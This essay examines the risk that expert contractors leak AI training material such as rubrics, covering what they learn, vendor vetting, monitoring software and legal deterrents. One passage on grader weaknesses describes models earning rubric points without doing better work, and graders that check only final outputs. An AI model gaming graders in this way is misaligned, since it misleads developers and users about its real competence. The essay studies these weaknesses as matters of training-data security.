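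The choice of topics can also reveal where a developer's data is thin. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters trained a model for law, tax and journalism. The company steered its collection of material from human specialists towards subjects that were sparse in the existing training data. That is a sensible way to spend money on experts, but a tax lawyer who receives thirty assignments on the same obscure rule can infer what the developer lacks from the assignments alone.

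Builders also learn where the current model fails, because finding failures is often their job. According to 凤凰网, developers sometimes want rubrics only for problems that their models can't yet solve, so a worker writes a request, sees how a model handles it, and makes it harder until the model gets it wrong. The feature describes models that can pass advanced physics exams but tell a traveller to change trains between two lines that never meet. Finding such failures takes time, and one retail specialist initially had eight hours for each task. A ready-made list of them would save a rival a lot of that work.

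For APEX-Agents, the experts could try their drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. All three models were publicly available, so anyone with enough patience could have found the same failures. But if a client supplies an unreleased model, the contractor may learn its limits before any customer has tried it. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens.

The third thing a builder learns is how the grader goes wrong. Training rewards whatever the grader accepts, so a model can get better at earning points without getting better at the work. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) studied one version of this problem in *When Rubrics Fail*. They inserted one error into each of a set of answers to medical questions, then graded the original and altered versions against the same rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged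 that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. Yet the two versions often received the same score. In one case, an answer with a hundredfold error in the dose scored as well as the safe one.

The rubrics caught errors most reliably when a criterion checked the relevant fact. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from a set of detailed rubrics. Among the hardest pairs, the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. No rubric can include a criterion for every mistake a model might make.

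The automatic grader that applies the criteria seems much sounder. Vidgen and colleagues found that the grader for APEX-Agents disagreed with human experts on 11 of 747 judgments. However, it sees only the finished output and a log of changes, not the steps that led to them, so a model that reached the right figure by a bad method would still pass. Mercor has published this about APEX-Agents, but the equivalent facts about a private environment would be secret, and its builders would know them.

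A rival could use such knowledge to write better rubrics than the developer's. It would also give an outsider some idea of which mistakes the finished model still makes, since training is unlikely to correct errors that the grader misses.

### Why the reader's expertise matters

If a crowdworker and an intensive-care doctor each saw the haemophilia rubric for ten minutes and then had to reproduce it without notes, the crowdworker might remember that the answer should mention calling for help. The doctor would already know why that comes first and what the right dose depends on, so would only need to remember the points. The doctor could probably also write a similar rubric for a ruptured aneurysm. People generally remember things more easily when they understand them, although nobody seems to have tested this on training rubrics.

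In the private-equity task, too, someone outside finance could memorise the figure 29.79%, but it is useless without the spreadsheet. A banker would be more likely to remember the design, in which changing one assumption about payroll growth affects the whole model and the rubric checks ten separate results. The banker could reuse that design in a task about a hotel chain without repeating any sentence or number from the original.

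A specialist can also tell which parts of a rubric are wrong. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) describes how physicians adapted HealthBench for Japan. They found a criterion that gave +2 points for telling a user that an unknown mixture of herbs could cure migraines, and changed the score to −2. They also resolved a contradiction between two criteria about caffeine and breastfeeding by specifying how much caffeine has little effect on the milk. A thief without medical training might well have copied both mistakes into a model.

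Much of a large rubric collection may reduce to a list short enough to remember. HealthBench has 34 general criteria that several physicians agreed on, and 3,671 of its 5,000 conversations use at least one of them. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each, roughly 40% of the criteria recur in more than 20 cases. *Health-SCORE* (2026) used 29 general criteria as rewards for training a model, and in a test on HealthBench this approach did better than looking up relevant items from existing rubrics. The test used a small model, so the result may not hold for frontier models. Still, if 29 criteria are enough to improve a model, a doctor who has spent three months on a project could remember most of them after leaving.

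Language models can now do some of the specialist's work, which reduces the specialist's advantage. A thief who has the files can ask a chatbot to explain a rubric, look for errors and write a hundred variations. But a chatbot can't recover what nobody wrote down, so the advantage is probably greater for what the specialist remembers than for stolen documents.

The other reason is that much of what an expert could pass on was never the developer's secret. Any intensive-care doctor knows to call for help when a patient's blood pressure keeps falling, and a rival can hire one. The developer adds the decision to give this ten points and the discovery that its model tends to forget it. A rival would have trouble getting those two details elsewhere, and they are brief enough to mention in casual conversation.

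### Real users' conversations

Some reviewers see material that would hurt people outside the industry if it leaked. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt or a whole conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises several possible replies.

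The dashboard doesn't show usernames, and OpenAI uses software to try to remove personal information before reviewers see the conversations, though it acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through. Above some prompts, reviewers also see a "user memories summary", which describes how the person has used ChatGPT before and sometimes includes where they may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they told it private. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review.

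The article was itself based on a leak. Cox had seen instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and real prompts, and had spoken to someone who works with them. The documents revealed a little about OpenAI's priorities, such as making ChatGPT less inclined to flatter users or talk as if it were human, but a competitor could have guessed that much. The conversations are more serious, and an estimate of V based on what a rival would pay leaves out the harm to the people who wrote them.

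The turn to experts is not to blame for this exposure. Rating a chatbot's tone doesn't require a licence or a doctorate, and the InstructGPT contractors were already working with real users' prompts in 2022, after OpenAI had filtered the prompts for personal information. Meta's contractors have also seen personal details. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it deliberately limits what they see, but that its policies allow access to some personal information for projects on personalisation. Expertise could still increase the risk in some cases. A doctor who reads about a rare illness in a named town may be able to identify the patient, where a generalist would notice nothing.

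### What many experts never learn

Katya, the content marketer who wrote rubrics for Mercor, never found out whose model she was training or what the project was for. Her managers spoke only of "the client". Hiding the client's name is a common precaution, and it makes some leaks much less useful, such as a list of failures that a competitor can't match to a model. It doesn't make a good rubric less useful, though, because a competitor can use the rubric without knowing who commissioned it.

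Experts can sometimes guess which model wrote an answer. OpenAI removed model names from the files that GDPval's graders saw, but didn't change the style or content. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may still have recognised the models, since OpenAI's often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Someone who sees hundreds of answers from the same model would have an even better chance of recognising it. Such a guess may be good enough for a competitor, even though it is weaker evidence than a name on a contract.

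Most experts also see only their own field. A banker who works on APEX writes banking tasks and has little reason to see the medical ones. To learn a developer's plans across all the professions, a rival would need leaks from many people, or one leak from someone at the vendor who supervises several projects.

Some expert work involves very little context. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten physicians to read patients' descriptions of their symptoms and answer yes or no to whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, and needed a test or referral. Three yes-or-no answers carry at most three bits, less than a ranking of four chatbot replies. The study was testing whether models change their advice when a patient's gender or tone changes, but no physician saw two versions of the same case, so a physician who leaked every answer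 would have revealed almost nothing about the experiment. Developers could divide up some of their own work in the same way, though people probably cannot write a good rubric without knowing what it is meant to reward.

The material also goes out of date. When Mercor published APEX-Agents in January 2026, the best model completed 24.0% of the tasks on a single attempt. An undated later post, Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards*, reported a record of 49.6%. By September, Mercor (2026) had revised the test, and GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of the new version's tasks on all four of its attempts. In January, no model had solved more than 13.4% on all eight attempts, though the different tasks and number of attempts make this a loose comparison. Scores also rose on HealthBench's hardest conversations, from below 32% for leading models when OpenAI selected the conversations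 to 46% for GPT-5.

A list of what a model got wrong in January could therefore be nearly useless by the autumn as a guide to the developer's current products. Knowledge of how to write a rubric that a model can't easily cheat should last longer, because developers will need such rubrics for the next model too. Knowledge of medical and legal standards should last longer still, because those standards change more slowly.

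## How well are experts vetted, and what can vetting catch?

Vetting lowers p, the chance that any one worker leaks, by keeping riskier people off the project. Vendors also vet recruits to check their skill. Because one application process serves both purposes, it can look more protective than it is. For example, testing a lawyer's knowledge of tax doesn't show whether the lawyer is honest.

### From CV to first task

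Mercor publishes most of its vetting procedure. A recruit submits a CV and then talks to an automated interviewer on camera. According to Mercor's *AI Interview*, the interview usually takes about 20 minutes, and software transcribes and scores the answers. Mercor calls it the "only method for screening candidates", so candidates cannot ask for a human interviewer. They may retake an interview up to three times, and the result counts for any other job that requires the same interview. Katya, the content marketer, was interviewed by "Melvin", a male voice that asked specific questions about her CV. The interview seems a reasonable test of whether someone can talk sensibly about a subject. It is a weak test of honesty, although an applicant who had invented a job might struggle with the details.

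Some interviews are much shorter. Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, at $50 to $60 an hour, requires postgraduate study or a few years' experience with a degree from a "prestigious institution". Applicants have a three-minute conversation with the AI interviewer, then complete a brief paid assessment.

For certain projects, Mercor sets a longer paid trial. Mercor's *Work Trials* describes it as four to six hours on a task resembling the real work. A project lead reviews the result. This is probably the best test of skill in the process, because it samples the job. But the trial comes early, and its checklist doesn't include a background check, although applicants must sign the confidentiality agreement and verify their identity while setting up payments. An applicant Mercor later rejects may therefore have spent up to six hours with material much like the client's. How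 much this reveals about the client's work depends on how closely the trial copies a live project.

A Mercor applicant who receives an offer must tick a box confirming that their profile is up to date. Mercor's *Project Onboarding* treats the signature that follows as a promise that the profile is accurate. The promise doesn't verify the profile, but it might help Mercor in a dispute with someone who lied.

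An outside company, Persona, then runs the identity check, which requires a government document and a short selfie video. In most cases, recruits repeat the check each time they accept an offer, according to Mercor's *ID Verification*.

The background check is the only step aimed directly at trustworthiness. Mercor's *Background Check* describes searches of criminal records, sanctions lists, terrorism and money-laundering watchlists, and lawsuits that suggest a pattern of fraud or malpractice. For legal and financial roles, the search can include professional disciplinary databases. A history of fraud, embezzlement or insider trading may disqualify a recruit, though Mercor considers how long ago the offence was and any evidence of rehabilitation. The recruit supplies seven years of addresses, waits about a week, and cannot start work until the check clears.

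What a background check can find depends on the country. In Germany, it draws on the national criminal register. For Kuwait, Mongolia, Namibia and three other countries, Mercor lists the check as a search of public sources, such as sanctions lists, watchlists and news reports, although it also explains how to get a police certificate in those countries. A public-source search could easily miss someone whose embezzlement case was never in the news.

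A pass lasts five years, and Mercor reuses it for new projects that need the same type of check. That helps explain how quickly people can start. 凤凰网 reports that one of Katya's later offers invited her to an introductory Zoom call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing. However, if someone commits a disqualifying offence at a random point in the five years, the next routine check will be two and a half years away on average.

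| Step | Does it test skill? | Does it test trustworthiness? |
|---|---|---|
| CV | Weakly, since the applicant writes it | No |
| Automated interview | Yes | Barely, though it may expose an invented job |
| Paid trial | Yes, more directly than any other step | Barely |
| Identity document and selfie video | No | Only by establishing whose record to search |
| Credential check, where a vendor makes one | Partly | Partly, since it can expose a lie |
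| Background check | No | Yes, for offences that left a record |

Whether anyone checks a recruit's degree is unclear. According to Mercor's identity page, the background check covers employment and education history. Its background check policy lists criminal, court, sanctions and disciplinary searches, but no enquiry to a university or former employer. Mercor may verify degrees only for certain projects, or one of the two pages may be wrong.

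Checking credentials would probably not cost much by the standards of this industry. If it took half an hour per person at $50 an hour, checking all of Mercor's roughly 30,000 active contractors would cost $750,000, less than a fifth of what the firm reportedly pays out in a day. Half an hour is a guess, and a university abroad might take weeks to reply. The bigger obstacle is that many kinds of expertise have no credentials to check. 凤凰网 mentions a listing for a specialist in the humour of North American teenagers, who had to be able to explain jokes in clear, logical language. No university or licensing board can vouch for that skill, so the vendor has to rely on its own tests.

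Other vendors have different rules. Handshake AI's *Understanding the Background Check Process* explains that only some of its customers require a background check, and that recruits on those projects can continue onboarding while they wait for the result. iMerit's *Background Check* makes the check compulsory for all the experts it calls "Scholars", and anyone who refuses is removed from the firm's work platforms. So whether a doctor grading medical answers has passed a criminal record search may depend on the vendor or customer.

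### What a crowd platform asked for

The obvious comparison is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs*.

Mechanical Turk's workers were less anonymous than their reputation suggests. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* required them to provide accurate details, supply more information if Amazon wanted to verify their identity, and link their account to a single Amazon customer account. Amazon seems to have wanted this information mainly so it could pay people legally. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* grouped identity verification with tax information, and the blog Behind the Enemy Lines (2017) suggested that Amazon probably compared American workers' Social Security numbers with other personal data. If the match was uncertain, Amazon had reason to turn the person away, because wrongly rejecting an honest worker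 would harm it less than admitting a money launderer.

Amazon therefore often knew who a worker was, but the client saw only a string of 14 letters and digits. But Amazon used the same string on its other sites, and *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) explains that a web search for it could lead to the worker's product reviews and, through them, to a name. A client trying to trace a leak could not have counted on this and would normally have needed Amazon's help.

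Crowd platforms also had trouble making sure that each account belonged to a different person. *Beyond AMT* (2013) described relatively few safeguards against fraud and cited anecdotal evidence that platforms did little to enforce their bans on multiple accounts. This evidence is old, and crowdworkers at the time were labelling photographs and filling in surveys, so a developer had less to lose from a duplicate account.

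Expert vendors' identity checks are somewhat better than Mechanical Turk's, and their background checks are much more thorough. A Mechanical Turk account showed that a real person was probably collecting the money, but not whether that person had been convicted of fraud. A Mercor client can reasonably expect to know that most of its contractors have no such conviction. The client may still not learn the contractors' names, since the vendor holds the files, but the vendor can connect a name to a piece of work if it needs to.

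### Accounts for sale and borrowed names

All of this assumes that the person who passed the checks is doing the work. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, investigators followed a Facebook advertisement to a WhatsApp group whose organiser had a Kenyan phone number. The organiser offered "verified Outlier accounts" in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Outlier is part of Scale AI and pays people to train models. In these arrangements, the account owner and the person who does the tasks split the pay. The group used the name of Remotasks, another Scale business, but AlgorithmWatch found no sign of an official connection.

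The trade extends beyond one WhatsApp group. Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to AI training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters alerted it. The leading AI training companies ban resale and told Business Insider that they have safeguards against it.

A hundred is the number of groups, and the number of rented accounts could be much higher or lower. Some of the accounts on offer are fake, so at least some of the people offering them are cheating would-be workers. The advertisements also don't show how many of the accounts belong to credentialed specialists. But sellers advertise accounts as "verified", presumably because buyers expect verification to matter. Stricter checks probably make an honest person's account harder to replace and therefore more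 valuable.

When a verified account is rented out, the name, face and clean background check that the vendor has on file belong to someone who isn't doing the work. If a rubric leaks, the vendor will pursue the account's owner, who may have no idea where it went. Mercor repeats its identity check for most new offers, which should make it harder to hand an account to someone else between projects. Catching a handover during a project depends on monitoring.

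Invented credentials are harder to count, because vendors that don't check degrees won't discover false ones, and vendors that do discover them have little reason to disclose them. Skill tests limit the harm to the data, since someone who writes excellent chemistry problems is useful with or without the doctorate they claim. But skill tests don't help with security, because a skilled person who lied about a degree has shown a willingness to deceive the vendor and will still be given confidential material.

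The most worrying impostors work for a government. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by specialists from the security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and several other institutions, reports that North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get IT jobs at American companies. Those were ordinary IT jobs rather than training data work, but expert data work has the same attractions. It is remote, it pays well, and the recruit may never meet anyone from the vendor in person.

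Most of Mercor's steps would do little against such a recruit. The interview and the trial test ability, and a North Korean programmer may be very able. If the identity check fails, the background check would examine the record of the person whose identity was stolen, and that record may well be clean. WorkMarket, a platform for managing freelancers, says in its *Background Check FAQs* that one standard component compares a worker's Social Security number with credit and public records. This can turn up other names and addresses to search, but WorkMarket warns against using it to confirm identity.

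An impostor employed by a state might also do more harm than one who only wants wages, because the state can give stolen training material to engineers who know how to use it. Somebody renting an account to earn extra money would first have to find a buyer.

### What a commercial check leaves out

Gekker and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research, and ranked possible improvements to AI security with the help of a workshop. Government-style vetting for staff in sensitive roles at AI companies came tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance. So the participants thought it was worth doing, but not among the most urgent improvements.

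Gekker and colleagues call the commercial background checks that most technology companies use "insufficient" for the threats AI developers face. A typical check covers criminal records and previous employment. It cannot show whether someone has debts that leave them open to blackmail, has troubling contacts with a foreign intelligence service, or is vulnerable to coercion.

Investigators for a US government security clearance try to answer those questions. They look into a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment and social media. They take fingerprints and may use a polygraph, and lying to them can have legal consequences. Mercor's check goes further than a typical background check by searching lawsuits, sanctions lists and news reports, but Mercor doesn't list debts or foreign contacts among the things it looks for.

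Irregular sells security services to AI companies and discloses that several of the agenda's recommendations could bring it business. Personnel vetting isn't one of the recommendations it names, so the conflict of interest matters less here than elsewhere in the agenda. A bigger limitation is that Gekker and colleagues offer expert judgment and a few cases, without an estimate of how many leakers a deeper check would have stopped. One case is a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. It shows that insiders can do great damage, but not that an investigator would have found anything suspicious when Google hired him.

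Clearance-style vetting would also be difficult to apply to a data vendor's workforce. The agenda mainly covers staff at AI companies, although it mentions contractors and training data. A clearance investigation makes sense for an engineer who will handle a model's weights for years, but few people would submit to questions about their mental health for a side job that might end within days. Gekker and colleagues suggest using only selected parts of the clearance process for some roles. They also warn that overly strict vetting can slow research and put off talented people.

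Clearance investigators treat financial trouble as a possible weakness because someone who badly needs money may be easier to bribe. But many people, including Katya, take this work because they are short of money. A vendor that rejected everyone under financial pressure would lose much of its workforce, and most of the people it rejected would never have leaked anything.

The same problem affects any attempt to predict disloyalty, because disloyalty is rare. Suppose that 150 of 30,000 contractors will leak, which is the 0.5% rate from the earlier invented example. Even a very good test, one that flags 80% of future leakers and only 5% of everyone else, would flag 120 leakers and about 1,490 innocent people. The vendor would turn away roughly twelve honest experts for each leaker it stopped. Vendors have good reason to look for recorded offences instead, because they can verify a conviction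 and a recruit can dispute it if the record is wrong.

### What perfect screening could do

Even a check that never made a mistake could find only what was there on the day. Let q be the share of future leakers who, when the vendor hires them, already have an intention, a record or a false identity that a check could in principle discover. Let d be the share of those people whom the vendor actually detects. Then, roughly,

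p after screening = p × (1 − q × d)

In the hypothetical comparison between crowdworkers and experts, the chance of a leak per expert had to fall from 0.5% to 0.2% for the expected losses to match. If 0.5% is the rate before screening, even a perfect check (d = 1) would achieve that reduction only if at least 60% of future leakers showed some warning sign when they joined. If the vendor detected only 80% of the people with warning signs, at least 75% of future leakers would have to show one.

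Carelessness alone could make that impossible. Suppose half of all leaks come from people who meant no harm and had nothing in their past to suggest a risk. Then q cannot exceed one half, and even perfect screening leaves p at 0.25% or higher. The experts' expected loss would still be a quarter larger than the crowd's.

Espionage cases show why the date of a check matters. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the dangers of AI systems inside government, lists several Americans who misused access their government gave them. Ana Montes, who analysed Cuba for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, was already working for Cuban intelligence when the agency hired her in 1985, so a perfect check would have stopped her. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and began spying for the Soviet Union about three years later, so even a perfect check in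 1976 might have found nothing. He was not arrested until 2001.

The cases of the spies Montes and Hanssen can't be used to estimate q for contract lawyers and physicists, who face different temptations. But the agencies that hired Montes and Hanssen investigated people far more thoroughly than a data vendor does. Delaney and colleagues conclude that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from insiders, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. The US government now vets cleared staff continuously to try to deal with changes over time, whereas a pass from Mercor can stand for five years.

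Data work can also give people reasons to break the rules that they didn't have when they signed up. The retail specialist whom 凤凰网 interviewed had her time limit for each task cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, and she started asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompts so that models would fail on them. Data vendors strictly forbid workers to use AI in this way. A hiring interview couldn't have revealed that she would do this, because she presumably didn't intend to until the deadlines became impossible. Although she wasn't trying to help a competitor, she put prompts from a confidential project into chatbots run by other companies, which counts as a careless leak even if nobody at those companies ever reads them.

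Pistillo and colleagues note that US government definitions of insider risk include this sort of unintended harm. Background checks are a poor way to prevent it because they don't identify people who post screenshots without thinking, and a surgeon with a spotless record may still be bad at managing file permissions.

Vetting should therefore be most effective against impostors, if the identity check works and the same person keeps using the account. It should also exclude deliberate leakers whose earlier dishonesty led to a conviction, a disciplinary finding or at least a news report. It misses the rest, including anyone who acquires a grievance or a debt after being vetted. It does nothing to stop outsiders from breaking into the vendor's systems, where they could also steal the identity documents collected for vetting.

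Vetting is least suited to catching leaks of retained knowledge, because they don't require anyone to be dishonest. A cardiologist with a clean record will remember how to write a good rubric just as well as one convicted of fraud. Skill tests may even increase this kind of leak, because they select people who understand the work quickly and can explain their reasoning. These people are the most likely to leave a project able to do the same work for someone else.

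## Does having a name and a career at stake deter experts from leaking?

Screening can only remove people who look risky before a project starts. Deterrence works on the rest, by making a leak cost the leaker more than it is worth. Suppose a competitor offers a contractor a sum G for a batch of rubrics. Leaving conscience aside, the contractor has a reason to refuse if

G < c × L

where c is the chance that someone identifies the leaker and acts on it, and L is what the leaker then loses. The argument for experts is that both c and L are higher for them than for an anonymous worker abroad.

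| Possible deterrent | Anonymous crowdworker abroad | Licensed professional in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can connect the work to a name | Partly, since the platform often knew the name but the client did not | Yes |
| Software records the work | Not usually on older platforms, but yes on some newer ones | Yes, at several vendors |
| The worker has signed a confidentiality agreement | Often | Yes |
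| A court can easily enforce the agreement | No | Yes |
| The worker has a licence to lose | No | Yes |
| The worker has well-paid future work to lose | Not much | More, as long as the projects last |

### Can a vendor trace a leak?

Mercor requires contractors to run the time-tracking program Insightful on their own computers. According to Mercor's conduct policy, it takes "a small number of screenshots per hour" while the timer is running and collects other signs of activity. Each expert may have only one account, in their legal name. Since 17 July 2026, Mercor has blocked sign-ins through VPNs and other services that hide a user's location, with no exceptions. Staff review activity for several kinds of misconduct, including sharing project content outside approved channels.

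Leaks don't seem to be the main reason for this monitoring. A customer story about Insightful on the website People Managing People describes the problem as "work fraud" among remote workers, whose hours Mercor bills to its clients. A tool that checks whether someone is working may be poor at detecting theft. If Insightful took six screenshots an hour at random moments, and a contractor needed 30 seconds to copy a rubric into a personal file, a screenshot would have about a 5% chance of catching it. Screenshots wouldn't show a contractor photographing the screen with a phone.

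Contractors can also stop Insightful's timer, which stops the screen recording. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine. One of them, a television writer he calls Chris, switched Insightful off while reading instructions so that he would seem to work faster. The retail specialist who asked ChatGPT and Copilot for help had switched it off first. Both had confidential material open while it was off.

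A vendor may do better by checking who had access to the leaked material. If a rubric has one author and five reviewers, as a GDPval task might, there are only six suspects. About 5,000 people received the instructions for Mercor's project for Meta, so if one of them posted the instructions online, checking access wouldn't narrow the search much. A leak of a client's priorities is even harder to trace, because a contractor can pass them on in conversation. Tracing therefore probably works better for individual files than for general knowledge, which may be worth more to a rival.

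None of this is specific to experts. Scale AI's Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelancers, and in October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria about how Scale monitors them. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes up to 19 trackers that log keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the data could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session. Such a video would be much more useful for tracing a leak than a few screenshots an hour.

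The complaints could eventually make such records rarer in Europe. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. No regulator has found that Scale broke the law.

Monitoring creates another legal risk for vendors in the United States. Contractors have filed class actions arguing that vendors exert "extraordinary control" over them and should therefore treat them as employees. Recording more of the working day may help a vendor trace a leak, but it may also weaken the vendor's argument that its contractors are independent. The screenshots are also extra copies of confidential tasks, and lawsuits filed after the Mercor breach allege that it exposed some of them, as Bindley (2026) reported in *The Wall Street Journal*.

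### Who can sue a contractor, and for what?

The expert's confidentiality agreement is with the vendor, so the vendor is the one most likely to sue the expert for breach of contract. The developer can sue more directly under trade-secret law. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a company sue in federal court over information that it has taken reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A private rubric would probably qualify. Deliberately stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime.

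Ordinary data workers' contracts impose similar duties. TELUS Digital's *Contributor Services Agreement*, a contract for people who do tasks such as recording their movements, treats rating guidelines, training documents and "know-how" as confidential. But it is difficult to enforce against someone in another country, because an American company would have to sue in a foreign court, or win at home and then persuade a foreign court to recognise the judgment. Few companies would do that to recover money from someone who earned a few dollars an hour.

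An arbitration lawyer in Chicago is much easier to sue than a worker abroad, and some vendors recruit such lawyers. Mercor's *US-Based Arbitration Lawyer* listing offers $100 an hour to American attorneys with at least ten years of practice. But moving to experts doesn't always bring workers within reach of American courts. The physicians who wrote HealthBench came from 60 countries, while many of Mechanical Turk's workers lived in the United States and would be easier to sue than a physician abroad.

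An American court may also award damages that the contractor can't pay. Futurism cites a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the past year, and nearly a quarter had relied on public assistance. The study covers data workers in general, so it may not reflect the finances of cardiologists. But the article also describes a woman with an Ivy League doctorate who was living on food stamps when she applied for a $55-an-hour job at Mercor. Someone in her position would probably worry about losing the income before worrying about a million-dollar judgment.

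The law also leaves experts free to use much of what they know. TELUS Digital's contract exempts anything the worker rightfully knew beforehand, and a tax lawyer starts a tax project knowing far more than a generalist would. Mercor bans contractors from reusing work, but its *On LinkedIn and Professional Networks* allows them to "use the skills you have developed in other parts of your life". Hrdy and Seaman (2024) point out in their *Yale Law Journal* article, *Beyond Trade Secrecy*, that confidentiality agreements often reach beyond trade secrets, and recommend that these agreements exclude general knowledge, skill and experience. So the threat of a lawsuit can deter an expert from copying a rubric, but it is a weak deterrent against reusing the knowledge of how to write one.

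### Has anyone actually been caught?

There seem to be no publicly known lawsuits against individual expert contractors for leaking training material, and no well-documented cases of vendors dismissing them for it. It isn't clear whether any licensing body has disciplined someone for such a leak.

The closest case involves a manager, Eugene Ling, who was Scale's head of engagement management. Scale sued him and Mercor in September 2025, the month after he joined Mercor. According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), Scale alleges that he downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) adds that he allegedly saved them to a personal Google Drive while in contact with his future employer.

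If the allegations are true, Ling took the files despite having a reputation and career to lose and being within reach of an American court. The former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets faced the same risks. Two cases can't show how many people these risks deterred, because someone who decides not to steal leaves no court record. But Scale's lawsuit shows that a company in this business will sue an individual, at least when the documents are important and the defendant has gone to a rival. Lawyers said in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* that AI companies are increasingly using such suits against competitors and former employees. A contractor who earned $3,000 on a two-week project would be a less obvious target for a lawsuit.

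The lack of cases against contractors could mean that very few of them leak, that nobody notices the leaks, or that vendors deal with leakers quietly. The penalties in Mercor's conduct policy are withheld pay, removal from projects and suspension from the platform, none of which requires a court. Dzieza reports that Surge often cuts off workers on its Data Annotation Tech platform without telling them, and they log in one day to find no tasks. If Surge cut off a worker this way for leaking, the worker and people outside the company might never learn why.

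Formal disputes may also stay private. RBUS's *Read Before You Sign*, an anonymous site critical of the industry, lists binding arbitration among the terms workers accept. Punishing someone privately can still stop that person from leaking again, but it does little to deter others because they don't hear about it.

### Would a licence be at risk?

Losing a licence is the most frightening penalty on the list, since it could end a career outside AI. But professional rules exist mainly to protect patients and clients, not AI vendors.

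The main confidentiality rule in the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, covers information "relating to the representation of a client". A lawyer who writes rubrics for Mercor isn't representing Mercor or the developer in any legal matter, so the rule probably doesn't apply. Mercor also tells applicants in its listings that their work won't involve confidential information from "any employer, client, or institution". This presumably refers to the applicants' own employers and clients, since Mercor treats its projects as confidential too. If contractors follow this instruction, their work won't include any legal client's secrets that they could leak.

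Another of the Model Rules, which forbids dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation, may apply more broadly, since disciplinary authorities sometimes use it for conduct outside legal practice. It could plausibly cover a lawyer who signed a confidentiality agreement and then secretly sold the material, but probably not one who carelessly posted a screenshot. Medical regulators also have broad powers over unprofessional conduct, but a leaked rubric would be very different from their usual cases, and someone would first have to file a complaint.

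Most kinds of expert have no licence, including the chefs, archivists, reporters and wildlife-conservation scientists whom Dzieza lists among vendors' recruits. Physicists and software engineers, who are much closer to the centre of AI development, don't usually need one either. For them, the threat would have to come from damage to their reputation or the loss of future work.

### What does an expert stand to lose?

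A public accusation of selling confidential files could seriously harm a banker or a law firm partner, which probably makes such people more careful even if no professional body would get involved. But expert data work itself gives contractors unusually little reputation to lose. Mercor lets them say they worked for "Mercor Intelligence", but not that they worked for its clients, and they may describe projects only in general terms. Matthew McMullen, an executive with long experience of the industry, told Dzieza that the labs benefit from this because workers can't use their experience to demand more money. He calls the silence "their pricing power". It also means that a contractor who has kept a client's secrets for two years has little evidence of this to show other employers.

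Some experts prefer to hide the work. Chris knows award-winning producers and directors who do it to pay for food but don't advertise it. A public lawsuit would expose them as both AI trainers and leakers, so fear for their reputation might deter them more than most.

Future income varies even more between people. Dzieza interviewed a playwright who was making $10,000 a month and would be risking $120,000 a year by leaking. By contrast, *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay by a television writer, describes a project that was supposed to last two months at 20 hours a week. The writer worked about 10 hours a week for two weeks before the project ended one morning without warning.

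At $50 an hour, the median advertised rate, the project would have been worth about $8,700 as promised but was worth $1,000 as delivered. If a leaker has a 10% chance of losing the work, the expected penalty falls from $870 to $100. The 10% is made up for illustration, but the penalty would shrink by the same proportion at any other probability. Mercor charges about $2,000 for a single legal task, so one stolen task could be worth more than $100 even at a steep discount. When a vendor keeps cancelling projects, its contractors also learn to place less value on the next one.

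Experts who lose access to one vendor can still work for others. Dzieza found that people waiting for a Mercor project sign up with Handshake, Micro1 and Alignerr, and there seems to be no public blacklist to warn those firms about a leaker. But work is hard to find even for people with a clean record. Katya, the content marketer, applied for dozens of jobs at Mercor and got three. Someone with those odds might be very careful not to lose a good job.

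The incentive not to leak is weakest when a model has learned the expert's skill. A man with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he had written rubrics steadily for a year, until late 2025, when he could hardly find a question the model got wrong. The project ended, and he went five months without work. By then he knew a great deal about writing linguistics rubrics and had almost no income left for the vendor to take away.

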